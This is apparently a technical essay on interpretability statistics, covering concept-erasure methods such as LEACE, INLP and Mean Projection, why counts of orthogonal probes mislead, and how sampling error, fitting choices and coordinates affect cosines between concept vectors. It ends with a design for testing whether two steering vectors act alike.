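The same effect shows up in real activations. Jin and colleagues applied one LEACE-style deletion to features from V-JEPA 2, a video model, for the concept of a hand touching an object. They used images from different source videos to fit the deletion, train the new probe and score it. The new probe's AUROC was 0.876 when they fitted the deletion on 100 examples and 0.647 when they fitted it on 6,000. The score was still falling at the largest sample, so the experiment can't show where it would level off. The researchers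 decline to interpret the remaining score as evidence of a second route to the concept.

He and colleagues had far more data. They studied facial attributes, such as smiling, in the CelebA photograph collection, and fitted each LEACE deletion on roughly 93,000 images with 768-dimensional activations. A linear probe trained and scored on those same images had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On images of new people, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the image model. The formula above gives a d' of 0.18, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.55. The close match is partly luck, because the attributes are not balanced and the probes are not ideal, but sampling error can produce an AUROC of about this size without any second direction.

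### Where equal means fall short

Accuracy is not a convex loss, so it can be above chance even when the class means are equal, and it can go well above the 75 per cent in the earlier example. Suppose one class sits at −1 for 90 per cent of its examples and at 9 for the other 10 per cent, while every example of the other class sits at 0. Both means are 0, so logistic regression can't get a lower loss than a constant prediction. But a threshold at −0.5 gets 90 per cent of the first class and all of the second right, which is 95 per cent accuracy when the classes are equally common. Rarer and more extreme outliers would push accuracy closer to 100 per cent. The AUROC is also above chance, at 0.9 when lower values count as evidence for the first class.

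In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) recognised this weakness in Mean Projection and proposed replacing each mean with a Tukey median, a point that maximises the smallest number of data points in any half-space containing it. They proved that this variant forces a minimum number of errors on any linear classifier, and that no method that deletes a single direction can guarantee many more. In d dimensions, however, the guaranteed number of errors is only about 1/(d + 1) of the examples in the smaller class. Tukey medians are also very slow to compute in hundreds of dimensions, so the researchers used ordinary means in their experiments.

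Nonlinear probes are a larger gap in practice. In the CelebA experiments of He and colleagues, small neural networks trained on the activations after LEACE reached AUROCs of 0.863 to 0.903 on new people, compared with about 0.55 for linear probes. A concept can therefore be easy to recover even when it passes the equal-means test almost perfectly. This matters less for comparing two concept vectors, because both are linear objects, but it does rule out reporting that a deletion "removed the concept".

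### One projection against many rounds

Haghighatkhah and colleagues reran the 2020 gender experiments on GloVe word vectors, using Mean Projection instead of INLP. With male and female words as the two classes, deleting one direction reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6 per cent, while INLP needed 14 rounds to reach 50.51. With neutral words as a third class, they deleted two directions, the differences between the neutral mean and each of the other two means. Accuracy fell to 34.14 per cent, where chance is 33.3. INLP reached 34.9 per cent after 12 rounds.

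This test favours a single deletion because a single direction determined the labels. The theorem doesn't depend on that, but how close the result is to chance might.

The 2020 paper had offered an argument for the extra rounds. After 35 rounds, distances between word vectors matched human similarity judgements better (the correlation rose from 0.373 to 0.489), and scores on tests of gender stereotypes fell. Mean Projection alone raised the correlation only to 0.385. INLP may therefore have removed subtler traces of gender that one deletion missed.

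Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested this by replacing the later rounds with deletions of random directions, favouring directions with more variance in the data. Over 500 runs of each variant, Mean Projection followed by 34 random deletions gave an average correlation of 0.478, and eight rounds of INLP followed by 27 random deletions gave 0.486. INLP's 0.489 falls inside the 95 per cent interval for both. Random deletions alone gave 0.447, so most of the gain came from having fewer dimensions and very little from removing gender. Most of INLP's gain also came between rounds 8 and 14, when the gender classifier was already close to guessing.

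The stereotype scores were more mixed. Mean Projection plus random deletions matched INLP on one test, did slightly worse on another, and scored near zero on a third, where INLP had overshot into the opposite bias. Mean Projection's single deletion was no worse than INLP's 35 rounds at preventing nonlinear recovery. A small neural network still told male from female words 81.6 per cent of the time after Mean Projection, against 85.0 per cent after INLP. These results give little reason to think that INLP's later directions held gender information of their own, but removing them did disturb the rest of the space. INLP changed 43 of the 120 nearest neighbours of a random set of words, while Mean Projection changed 8.

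### The count as a measure of dimension

Some researchers nonetheless use the number of successful probes as a measurement. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, trained sequences of orthogonal probes on the activations of video models, for variables such as the speed and direction of a moving object. They treated the number of probes trained before performance fell to a set level as the variable's effective dimensionality. Each direction probe predicts two numbers, the sine and cosine of the angle, so they counted K direction probes as 2K dimensions. They stopped when the share of variance explained, R², fell below 0.3 for direction and below 0.1 for speed. Because these thresholds differ, the counts for the two variables are hard to compare, even within the study.

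Jin and colleagues wrote their paper partly in response. Their main result uses a family of activations that includes the example above, X = (S + aN, N), where a can be any number. Changing a mixes more or less of the second coordinate into the first. Subtracting a times the second coordinate undoes the change, so the activations contain the same information and allow the same linear predictions for every value of a. The concept always depends on S alone, and one deletion is always enough to remove it. Yet the INLP count is one when a = 0 and two for every other value. This holds for probes fitted by least squares with any finite penalty on large weights, and the researchers checked it numerically for penalties from 0 to 10.

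The jump from one to two exaggerates the practical change when a is small, because the signal left after the first deletion shrinks smoothly to zero as a approaches 0. A second probe in this family reaches at most 65 per cent accuracy, at a = 1, and about 57 per cent at a = 0.25. A stopping rule with a threshold may well report a count of one when a is small.

For the two-output probes that Joseph and colleagues used, the same kind of mixing raises the number of deleted dimensions from two to four, which is the whole activation space in that construction. The concept's true dimension is still two. In another example, with eight dimensions, deleting one direction at a time gave a count of two when the coordinates were a rotation of the original ones, and eight in each of 200 other coordinate systems that stretched some directions relative to others. This fits the earlier calculation, in which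 a run with exact probes continues until it has used up all the different noise levels.

They also ran the video study's published procedure on finite samples of artificial angle data. With 4,000 examples and no mixing, the procedure accepted one probe and rejected the second in all 20 runs. With a at 0.5 or above, it accepted at least two probes in all 20 runs, and at a = 1 it accepted nearly six on average. Smaller samples led to errors in both directions. With 1,000 examples, the procedure failed to accept a second probe in five of the 20 runs at a = 1, and with 500, it wrongly accepted a second probe in nine of the 20 runs without mixing.

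Jin and colleagues tested whether this matters for a trained network, whose activations come in definite coordinates rather than ones produced by a random mixing. They took features from V-JEPA 2, applied fixed invertible maps that stretched some directions up to ten times as much as others, deleted ten probe directions in the new coordinates, and mapped the result back before training a fresh probe. Before any deletion, the AUROC for hand contact was 0.822 in every coordinate system. After ten deletions, it was 0.665 in the original coordinates and averaged 0.776 in the stretched ones. It was higher in the stretched coordinates for all 25 combinations of map and data split. Rotations, which preserve lengths and angles, changed nothing. Jin and colleagues describe these runs as exploratory stress tests on a dataset they had already used heavily, and they do not estimate how many dimensions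 contact has.

If one replaced every activation x by Ax and the next layer's weights M by MA⁻¹, that layer would compute the same function, so behaviour alone can't determine which coordinates to use. But real networks also have normalisation steps and training penalties that depend on lengths in the original coordinates, so a researcher may have good reason to study the geometry there. Jin and colleagues accept this, as long as the researcher states the choice. Even with the coordinates fixed, though, the count doesn't measure the concept, because changing the noise while leaving the signal alone changes the count, as the two noisy copies of y showed.

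One way to get a count that doesn't depend on coordinates is to call two directions orthogonal when their scores are uncorrelated across the data, rather than when their dot product is zero. Jin and colleagues prove that the sequence of deletions is then the same in every coordinate system, if the probe's penalty on large weights changes with the coordinates too. For a binary concept, the deletion amounts to the LEACE edit, and the population count is one. They claim only that this notion of orthogonality is consistent, not that it is the right one for meaning.

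Much of the confusion comes from using "dimension" for several things. Jin and colleagues distinguish five quantities, which can have different values on the same data. The table gives their values for X = (S + N, N), where the concept is present when S is positive, and for X = (S, N), where it is present when S is above 1 or below −1.

| Quantity | What it counts | Concept: S positive | Concept: S far from 0 |
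|---|---|---|---|
| Generating dimension | Hidden variables that determine the label | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient linear dimension | Fewest linear scores that keep all the information about the label | 1 | 1 |
| Cross-covariance rank | Dimensions spanned by differences between class means | 1 | 0 |
| Iterative erasure count | Deletions before the stopping rule ends the run | 2 | 0 |
| Linear guarding rank | Smallest edit that meets a stated standard of removal | 1 | 0 for equal means, 1 for full independence |

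The second concept has equal class means because large positive and large negative values cancel. A least-squares probe gives it zero weight, so INLP never starts and the count is zero. That count is as misleading about the concept as the count of two in the first case.

Jin and colleagues object only to reading the number of successful orthogonal probes as the size of the concept. INLP's edited activations are still linearly guarded to whatever standard the researcher tested, and the layer-by-layer readings and steering results in the video study don't depend on the count. But when concept vectors are compared across contexts, a long run of successful orthogonal probes in either context is no evidence that the concept has many directions, which could otherwise explain a low cosine between the vectors.

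### When more than one direction is real

Some concepts do need several directions, which can be found from the class means. Three classes whose means form a triangle need two deletions. Three classes whose means lie on one line, such as low, medium and high, need only one, so the number of labels gives only an upper limit. Direction of motion is an angle, and the average activations for different angles may trace out a circle, which needs at least two dimensions, for sine and cosine. The number of directions a concept needs is best estimated by counting the independent differences among the class means that are larger than sampling error, and checking them on held-out data.

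A binary concept can also need more than one direction if its mean difference points differently in different contexts. Suppose y appears on the first axis in context A, where activations are (y, 0) plus noise, and on the second axis in context B, where they are (0, y) plus noise. If both contexts are equally common, the mean difference of the pooled data lies along (1, 1). Deleting that direction turns (y, 0) into (y/2, −y/2) and (0, y) into (−y/2, y/2). The two contexts now cancel in the pooled data, so a linear probe scores 50 per cent. Within either context, a probe along (1, −1) still works, with opposite signs in A and B. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, accuracy within a context falls only from 98 to 92 per cent.

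The mean differences in this example have a cosine of 0 and the concept occupies two directions, but a single probe along (1, 1) still reads it in both contexts at 92 per cent. Conversely, a pooled probe can fail when the concept occupies only one direction. If y appears on the first axis in A and −y appears on the same axis in B, the pooled mean difference is zero and a pooled probe finds nothing, but deleting that one axis removes the concept from both contexts. The number of directions the concept occupies therefore depends on the number of independent mean differences, not the number of contexts.

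He and colleagues show that, in general, a concept remains linearly readable within a context after a pooled LEACE deletion unless that context's own mean difference is parallel to the pooled one. They also show that when the concept is more common in one context than in the other, the pooled difference contains part of the difference between the contexts. In their medical example, the concept is whether a chest X-ray shows a chest tube, and the context is whether the patient has a collapsed lung. About 88 per cent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11 per cent of those without. Deleting the pooled "tube" direction lowered the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731.

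To fix this, they compute the mean difference within each context and delete both, which removes at most two directions. The probe for collapsed lungs then kept an AUROC of 0.865. To check whether the second direction was real, they fitted the deletions on the same images they tested, which removes the error from applying a deletion to new data. A linear probe given the diagnosis still detected tubes with AUROCs of 0.564 and 0.530 in the two contexts after the pooled deletion, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 after the two-direction deletion. So the pooled deletion left a little signal behind. On new patients the probe reached 0.606 after the pooled deletion, which suggests that a good part of that figure was estimation error.

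Splitting data into contexts also makes each mean difference noisier. Only about 100 of the images used to fit the deletion showed a tube without a collapsed lung, and the activations had 768 dimensions. In that context, the probe's AUROC on new patients was slightly higher after the two-direction deletion (0.651) than after the pooled one (0.608). The direction fitted to those 100 images was probably so inaccurate that deleting it missed much of the signal. Two directions estimated from small samples can also look different even when the true ones are the same.

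## How low a cosine to expect when the representation has not changed

Two mean-difference vectors for the same concept, computed from separate samples of the same data, never have a cosine of exactly 1. With a few hundred examples and a few thousand dimensions, the cosine can be below 0.2. A researcher who finds a cosine of 0.16 between two contexts therefore needs to know what cosine the same method gives for separate samples from one context. The effect of sampling error is the easiest to calculate, but fitting choices, a change in the noise and the choice of coordinates can also produce a low cosine, and each needs its own check.

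### Sampling error

Suppose the noise is independent across d coordinates, with variance 1 in each, and the true class means are a distance D apart. Of n examples, half have the concept. Each estimated class mean averages n/2 examples, so its error has variance 2/n in each coordinate, and the error in the difference between the two means has variance 4/n. Summed over d coordinates, the squared length of that error is about 4d/n.

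In a high-dimensional space the error is nearly orthogonal to δ, so the estimated vector has a squared length of about D² + 4d/n. A second estimate from fresh examples has an error of the same size in an unrelated direction. The two estimates share only δ, so their dot product is about D². Dividing by their lengths gives

expected cosine ≈ D² / (D² + 4d/n)

The table gives the result for d = 4096. The accuracies are those of an ideal probe at each distance.

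| Examples per vector | D = 2 (84%) | D = 4 (98%) | D = 8 (above 99.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Two vectors for a concept that an ideal probe reads with 98 per cent accuracy can have a cosine of 0.16 even when the model has not changed. Chance moves that figure by only about 0.015 either way, so repeating the experiment would give a similarly low cosine and might make it look like a solid finding. Low accuracy on new data is one warning sign. A classifier that uses a vector estimated from 200 examples gets about 79 per cent, well below the ideal probe's 98 per cent.

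If the two contexts have different sample sizes, the expected cosine is the square root of the product of the two values. For D = 4, with 200 examples in one context and 10,000 in the other, it is √(0.16 × 0.91), or about 0.39, so collecting more data in only one context doesn't help much. When the noise differs between directions, the total noise variance, tr(Σ), replaces d in the formula.

Classifier-based vectors behave similarly. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the total variance of a logistic-regression concept vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of randomly chosen negative examples. They proved the same for the mean-difference vector. Repeated runs on an image classifier, for concepts such as "striped", roughly matched this rate. *α-TCAV* (2026) gives the same rate for both kinds of vector.

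Their setting keeps the positive examples fixed, which affects how closely two runs agree. They note that a typical concept in one widely used image dataset has about 50 examples. With 50 positives and unlimited negatives, the squared error is still d/50, the same as with 100 positives and 100 negatives. Two runs that reuse the same 50 positives would have a cosine close to 1 because they share this error. Two runs with different sets of 50 would have a cosine of about 0.16 in the D = 4 case.

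In real language models, the cosine can be higher than the formula predicts. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed steering vectors at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat for 36 behaviours, using pairs of prompts that differed in the answer at the end. Each vector averaged the differences within a random subset of pairs, and Braun compared it with a reference vector from all 500 pairs. For most behaviours the cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150, though how quickly it rose varied considerably between behaviours.

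The reference vector's pairs include the subset, so the two vectors share part of their error, which raises their cosine. To correct for this, let s be the total variance of a single pair's difference, in units of the squared length of δ. The cosine between the vector from m pairs and the vector from the N pairs that contain them is then about √((1 + s/N)/(1 + s/m)). If this cosine is 0.9 at m = 100 and N = 500, s is about 31, and two vectors from separate sets of 100 pairs would have a cosine of 1/(1 + 31/100), or about 0.76. This is the better baseline for comparing two contexts with 100 pairs each.

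With equal noise in 4,096 dimensions and D = 4, s would be 512. The gap is probably largely because both members of a pair share a question, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the noise. The formula is useful for planning a study, but the baseline for a particular dataset has to be estimated from that dataset.

### Measuring reliability and correcting for it

The reliability of a concept vector is the cosine between two estimates of it computed from separate samples. To measure it in context A, the researcher randomly splits A's texts into two halves with the same class balance, computes a vector from each half and takes the cosine between the two. Averaging over many random splits gives a steadier result.

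The cosine between vectors from two halves of the data gives the reliability of a vector from n/2 examples, which is lower than that of the full vector. If the half-sample value is r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a full-sample value of 2r/(1 + r). *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies this formula to measurements of how often irrelevant context changes a model's answers. For mean differences, it follows from the sampling formula, because halving n doubles the error term. In the case with 200 examples, the halves have an expected cosine of 0.089, so the full-sample value is 2 × 0.089/1.089 = 0.163, as calculated before. For a regularised probe, the Spearman–Brown formula holds only roughly, since the effect of the penalty also depends on the sample size.

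Once both contexts have a reliability, the correction is

corrected cosine = observed cosine / √(reliability in A × reliability in B)

Dividing the observed cosine by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities corrects for estimation error, because independent errors leave the dot product of the two estimates unchanged on average but lengthen each vector by a factor of 1/√reliability. If the reliability is 0.16 in both contexts, an observed cosine of 0.16 corrects to 1, and an observed cosine of 0.08 corrects to 0.5.

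A common mistake is to divide a full-sample cosine by half-sample reliabilities. In the 200-example case this gives 0.163/0.089, or about 1.8, but a cosine cannot exceed 1. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) does the same division with correlations across a model's attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) and for that reason treats the result only as a diagnostic. Another way to avoid the mistake is to use halves throughout, as *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) does for two noisy observers. Here that means dividing the cosines between A's halves and B's halves by the half-sample reliabilities.

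Splitting the data in half also helps when both contexts use the same texts, for example the same statements at the start and end of a conversation. With shared texts, an unusual statement pushes both vectors the same way, so their errors are not independent and the corrected cosine comes out too high. Comparing the vector from A's first half with the one from B's second half, and A's second with B's first, avoids this.

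The correction fails when reliability is close to zero. Suppose the true reliability is 0.02 in both contexts and the representation has not changed, so the expected cosine is also 0.02. With d = 4096, chance moves each estimate by about 0.016. A researcher could easily observe a cosine of 0.036 and reliabilities of 0.004, which gives a corrected value of 9, or a cosine of 0.004 and reliabilities of 0.036, which gives about 0.1.

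Researchers handle such cases in several ways. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) defines its square-root correction only for positive split-half correlations and flags or discards the rest. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes an estimator that replaces negative values with zero. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) cuts corrected correlations off at 1 and −1, and finds that its corrected results for short questionnaires depend on the minimum reliability required. None of these methods recovers the missing information, and cutting off at 1 would make the meaningless 9 above look like proof that nothing had changed.

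When reliability is too low, it is better to call the comparison unresolvable, as *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* does when the half-sample reliability of an effect is below 0.3. That threshold suits the paper's own data, but a sensible one for concept vectors depends on how much cosines vary by chance, and so on how the noise is spread across directions. The cosine between two independent error vectors with covariance Σ has a standard deviation of about √tr(Σ²)/tr(Σ). This is 1/64, or about 0.016, when the noise is equal in all 4,096 directions. If ten of the directions have a variance of 100 and the rest a variance of 1, it rises to 0.063, the same as for equal noise in about 250 dimensions. A reliability of 0.1 is therefore usable when the noise is equal but close to worthless when it is this uneven.

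Reliability estimated from random halves of a dataset also doesn't account for effects that both halves share. If every true statement in the dataset is about geography, both halves give a vector for truth about geography. Wenkmann and Garreau point to earlier work in which vectors for one concept, learned from different datasets, had low cosines. Nicolson and colleagues found that a vector trained on images with stripes on the left can represent "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general, and token position could plausibly have a similar effect in text. A second dataset for the same concept, run in context A, gives a baseline that includes such effects. If the cosine between the two datasets' vectors within A is 0.4, a cosine of 0.4 between A and B is little evidence that the representation changed.

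### Probes that differ only in how they were fitted

A probe direction can also vary because it is found by optimisation. As in INLP, gradient descent without a penalty doesn't change any part of the random starting weights that is orthogonal to every training activation. With 120 examples in 4,096 dimensions, that part lies in a subspace of at least 3,976 dimensions.

The leftover part of a probe has no effect on training accuracy, so two probes trained from different seeds can learn exactly the same thing and still have different leftovers. If each leftover is as long as the learned part, the cosine between the two probes is about 0.5. Training probes from several seeds in context A and recording the cosines between them shows whether this is happening. Running a penalised solver to convergence prevents it.

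### The same signal under different noise

In the first section, flipping the covariance changed the best probe direction but not the mean difference. A second example shows how such a change affects a probe's accuracy. In two dimensions, let both contexts have the same mean difference, δ = (4, 4), and the same midpoint between the classes. The noise variances on the two axes are 1 and 100 in context A, and 100 and 1 in context B.

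The cosine between the two mean differences is 1. The best probe direction is Σ⁻¹δ, so each weight is 4 divided by the noise variance on its axis. This gives (4, 0.04) in A, which is almost the first axis, and (0.04, 4) in B, which is almost the second. The cosine between the two probe directions is about 0.02.

A's probe is right 98 per cent of the time in A. In B, the shift between the classes along that probe is nearly the same, 4.04, but the noise has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, so d' drops from 4.02 to 0.40 and accuracy falls to 58 per cent. A new probe fitted in B is right 98 per cent of the time. Someone who saw only the probe cosine and the failed transfer would probably conclude that the concept had moved to a different direction, although the only change was that the low-noise axis became the high-noise one.

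The failure still matters to anyone who relies on A's probe, such as a developer who uses it to monitor a deployed model. It could also affect the model itself, if a later layer reads the concept along the first axis with fixed weights. But the finding to report is that the noise changed. The mean difference is not a good replacement for the probe, because a classifier along (1, 1) is only about 65 per cent accurate in each context.

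The constant λ that Sadeghi and Becker add to the noise variances, which acts as a penalty on large weights, changes the cosine as well. On the same data it gives:

| λ | Cosine between the two probes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 |

The cosine rises to 1 as both probes approach the shared mean difference. A paper could therefore report almost any cosine between 0.02 and 1 for these two contexts, depending on its choice of λ.

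Standardising the inputs separately in each context can lower the cosine even between mean-difference vectors. With equal class sizes, the total variances of the two coordinates, including the variance between classes, are 5 and 104 in A and 104 and 5 in B. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in that context gives mean differences of about (1.79, 0.39) in A and (0.39, 1.79) in B. Their cosine is 0.42, although the original vectors were identical. Using the same standard deviations in both contexts brings the cosine back to 1.

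So "the same recipe" has to include the same scaling, penalty, layer and token position, and studies should compare mean differences before probe weights. A study that needs probe weights can compute both probes with a single covariance matrix averaged over the two contexts, so that any remaining difference comes from the class means. In this example the averaged variance is 50.5 on both axes, and the cosine between the two probes is 1.

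A mean difference can be less reliable than a probe fitted to the same data, because its sampling error is largest along the directions where activations vary most, and a probe would give little weight to those directions. The reliability measurement would detect this.

### Which inner product

All the cosines so far use the plain dot product, which the largest coordinates can dominate. Suppose two vectors agree on 4,095 coordinates, each of them 1 or −1, but have 64 and −64 on the last one. The last coordinate contributes −4,096 to the dot product and the others contribute 4,095 in total, so the cosine is practically zero. If the vectors instead agreed on the large coordinate and were unrelated on the others, the cosine would be about 0.5.

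*Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) reviews work showing that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, have a few outlier dimensions with disproportionately large variance, often linked to how frequent a token is. To check whether a few coordinates dominate a cosine, a researcher can list the largest single-coordinate contributions to it or recompute it without the few largest coordinates.

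#### Changes of coordinates

A more general difficulty is that the coordinates are partly arbitrary. The invertible maps that changed the INLP count in the previous section also change cosines, and the model's outputs stay the same if the next layer's weights change to match. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, inserted such maps into small trained networks. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the cosines between pairs of activations changed by 0.13 on average while every prediction stayed the same, and in an image network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, they changed by 0.05.

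The nearest neighbours of each activation, by cosine, also changed. Cain reports an overlap score of about 0.72 for lists of ten neighbours and reads it as roughly 28 per cent of neighbours changing. But the score divides the number of shared neighbours by the size of the two lists' union, so about eight of the ten stayed the same. The networks were small and the transformations were inserted by hand, and Cain notes that normalisation layers and other structure in large transformers may restrict which coordinates are reasonable.

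For concept vectors the effect can be much larger than 0.13. Stretching the space tenfold along (1, 1) raises the cosine between the orthogonal vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) from 0 to 0.98. A suitable invertible linear map can give any two vectors that aren't parallel any cosine strictly between −1 and 1. Parallel vectors stay parallel under every such map, so whether two mean differences are the same up to length doesn't depend on the coordinates, but whether they are orthogonal does.

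The choice of coordinates is less of a problem when comparing two contexts in one model at one layer. Both vectors are in the same coordinates, so if the true mean differences agree, their cosine is 1 whatever those coordinates are. The choice can still make a small change look like a complete one. Comparing a model before and after further training is riskier, since training could change the coordinates.

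Some quantities don't depend on the choice of coordinates. When an invertible matrix M transforms the activations, a mean difference δ becomes Mδ and probe weights w become (Mᵀ)⁻¹w, so the dot product w·δ is unchanged. Two such quantities are the accuracy of A's probe in B and the score that Lampinen and colleagues tracked through conversations, which is a fixed probe's average gap between factual and non-factual answers.

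Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues argue in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that, in general, a similarity measure should not change under transformations that leave the model's output distribution the same. The ordinary cosine between concept vectors can change under such transformations, although normalisation and weight penalties are still a reason to study a trained network in its own coordinates.

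#### Output vectors and softmax

*Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026) proves how disconnected the cosine similarity between a language model's output vectors can be from the probabilities it produces. The model has one output vector for each token in its vocabulary. The dot product of that vector with the final activation is the token's score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The proof starts from the fact that adding the same vector to every output vector changes all the scores by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

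Adding a suitable v to every output vector can then give two of them, a and b, nearly any cosine. With v = −(a + b)/2, they become (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2, which point in opposite directions. In Nielsen's example, a = (1, 0.5) and b = (0.5, 1) have a cosine of 0.8. Adding (−0.75, −0.75) to every output vector makes it −1, and adding (−1.25, −0.25) makes it 1. The original model and the two shifted ones assign identical probabilities to every label for every input.

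Subtracting the average output vector removes this freedom, but the cosine still doesn't track the probabilities. Nielsen gives a centred example in which two labels with a cosine of 0.8 can never tie for most likely, because a third label scores higher whenever their scores are equal, while two labels with a cosine of about −0.6 can tie.

*What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* (Nielsen and Grivas, 2026; extended version presented at an ICML workshop) proves that cosines between *differences* of output vectors determine which rankings of the labels a softmax model can produce, while cosines between the output vectors themselves don't. For classifiers that decide each label separately with a sigmoid function, the plain cosines determine which combinations of labels are possible.

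The added vector v cancels in any difference, including a difference of means, so it can't affect a concept direction such as the output vector for "woman" minus the one for "man". An invertible change of coordinates can still alter the cosine between two such differences. Nielsen also states that the proof about output vectors does not show whether cosines between activations are meaningful.

#### Whitening and the "causal" inner product

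One response is to choose the coordinates by an explicit rule, such as whitening, which multiplies each vector by Σ^(−1/2) so that the data have the same variance in every direction. In Cain's digits network, the variances ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6 before whitening and were all about 1 afterwards. Cain recommends either stating a canonical choice like this one or using measures that don't depend on coordinates.

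If both contexts share a noise covariance, the cosine between δ_A and δ_B after whitening with it is the fraction of the best possible d' in B that A's probe achieves. If the best d' in B is 4 and the whitened cosine is 0.5, A's probe has a d' of 2 there and an accuracy of 84 per cent. Changing coordinates doesn't affect this cosine, because the covariance changes along with the vectors. If the covariances differ, the researcher has to choose one matrix for both contexts. Whitening each context with its own covariance would give a cosine of 0.2 in the example with δ = (4, 4), even though δ is the same in both contexts.

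Park and colleagues (2024) proposed a "causal" inner product, which whitens with the covariance of the output vectors instead of the activations. Under its assumptions, concepts that can vary independently of each other are orthogonal, so a low cosine would mean that two concepts are separable in the model's output. A low cosine under the plain dot product does not support that conclusion. Under the same assumptions, one framework covers both reading a concept and steering with it.

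However, whitening easily produces orthogonality. If the vocabulary had no more tokens than the space has dimensions, and the output vectors were linearly independent, whitening would make all of them exactly orthogonal regardless of what the tokens meant. Real vocabularies are larger, so the effect is only approximate, but near-orthogonality also appears for categories of randomly chosen words and for untrained output matrices. Even the vectors for joy and sadness are close to orthogonal, although one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine.

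Acharya and colleagues tested whether this geometry helps to carry a concept vector from one language to another. They fitted a rotation between the two languages' representations, with and without whitening, and measured the cosine between the transported vector and the target language's own vector. Over 68 combinations of model and language pair, whitening beat the plain method 50.3 per cent of the time. A control with the same variances but randomly chosen directions won 51.0 per cent of the time, and the difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.95). So the particular directions in the output matrix gave no measurable help. However, the test scored success with the ordinary cosine, which may be a little unfair to a method that assumes the ordinary cosine is the wrong measure.

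The same study, from May 2026, also found that concept vectors tend to avoid the directions in which output vectors vary most. For each of 27 concepts defined by word pairs, such as verb forms and country–capital pairs, the researchers took directions in order of decreasing variance until these covered half of the concept vector's squared length. Those directions held 93 per cent of the total variance on average, compared with 76 per cent for random vectors. Features from sparse autoencoders (networks trained to break activations into simpler parts) and the weights of linear probes also leaned towards the low-variance directions, so the tendency is unlikely to come only from subtracting one word's activation from another's.

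Two Llama 3.2 models and OLMoE-1B-7B do not show this preference when it is measured by the gap between concept and random vectors. The concepts are also simple, word-level ones, and the researchers leave open whether the result extends to ideas like honesty. The variance is that of the output matrix, and a direction with low variance there may have high variance in the activations.

Where the pattern does hold, a whitened cosine between concept vectors depends heavily on small components in the low-variance directions, and on the constant that researchers add to the variances to keep the inverse stable. In the 17 models, the highest variance was between 2,600 and 284,000 times the lowest. At a ratio of 10,000, a component along the lowest-variance direction counts as much after whitening as one 100 times longer along the highest-variance direction.

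### What to report with a cosine

A reader can't interpret a low cosine without the numbers that set its baseline. A useful report would include:

- The recipe for both vectors, with the layer, token position, scaling, penalty and number of examples per class in each context.
- The full-sample reliability in each context, from splits that keep whole texts together, with the raw cosine and the corrected one. If a reliability is within a few chance standard deviations of zero, the report should call the comparison unresolvable and leave out the corrected value.
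- The cosine between vectors from two different datasets within one context, if a second dataset exists.
- The cosine between mean differences, before any cosine between probe weights.
- The accuracy of A's probe in B next to that of a probe fitted in B, together with the noise along A's probe in both contexts.
- The inner product, including which covariance matrix and added constant any whitening used, and the result under the plain dot product as well.

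If a paper reported only a cosine of 0.16, most readers would conclude that the representation had changed. They would conclude the opposite if it also reported that the cosine was between mean differences from 200 examples per context, with reliabilities of 0.16 and 0.17 and a corrected cosine of 0.97.

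## Testing whether orthogonal vectors steer the model in the same way

Two concept vectors with a cosine near zero can still have the same effect on what a model writes. In the earlier case with 200 examples per context, the two estimated vectors have a cosine of 0.16 with each other, but each has a cosine of about 0.4 with the true mean difference. Both should therefore push the model towards the concept, roughly 40 per cent as strongly as the true vector at the same length. A researcher can check this by steering with each vector and comparing the outputs, with several controls.

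### How to compare two vectors

1. Fix the layer, the token positions, the prompts and the scoring method in advance. Score the concept and the coherence of the text separately, since a vector that is too strong produces nonsense.
2. Scale both vectors to the same length.
3. Add each vector at a range of strengths, from zero up to the point where the text breaks down. At a single strength, one vector may not have started to work while the other has already stopped.
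4. Use the outputs at strength zero as the baseline. A vector's effect is the change from this baseline.
5. Add several random vectors of the same length, to measure what any push of that size does.
6. Before looking at the results, choose a margin within which two effects count as equal. Call them equal only if the whole confidence interval for their difference lies inside the margin.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) follow much of this design in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. They vary the steering strength and have a language model judge each output for the concept and for coherence. They then fit a line to the share of outputs that show the concept and divide its slope by the vector's length, which gives a success rate per unit of length.

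Random vectors drawn evenly from all directions may be too weak a baseline. In one informal test on GPT-2, they had much less effect than random vectors drawn with the covariance of real activations, so both kinds are worth running.

The equivalence margin should depend on the size of the steering effect. Suppose the concept appears in 10 per cent of unsteered outputs, 70 per cent of outputs steered with vector A, and 64 per cent of outputs steered with vector B. A's effect is 60 points, so a margin of a quarter of that is 15 points. With 200 prompts per condition, the 90 per cent interval for the difference between A and B is about −2 to 14 points. This is within the margin, so the two effects count as equal. With 50 prompts, the interval is about −9 to 21 points, which extends beyond the margin, so the test is inconclusive.

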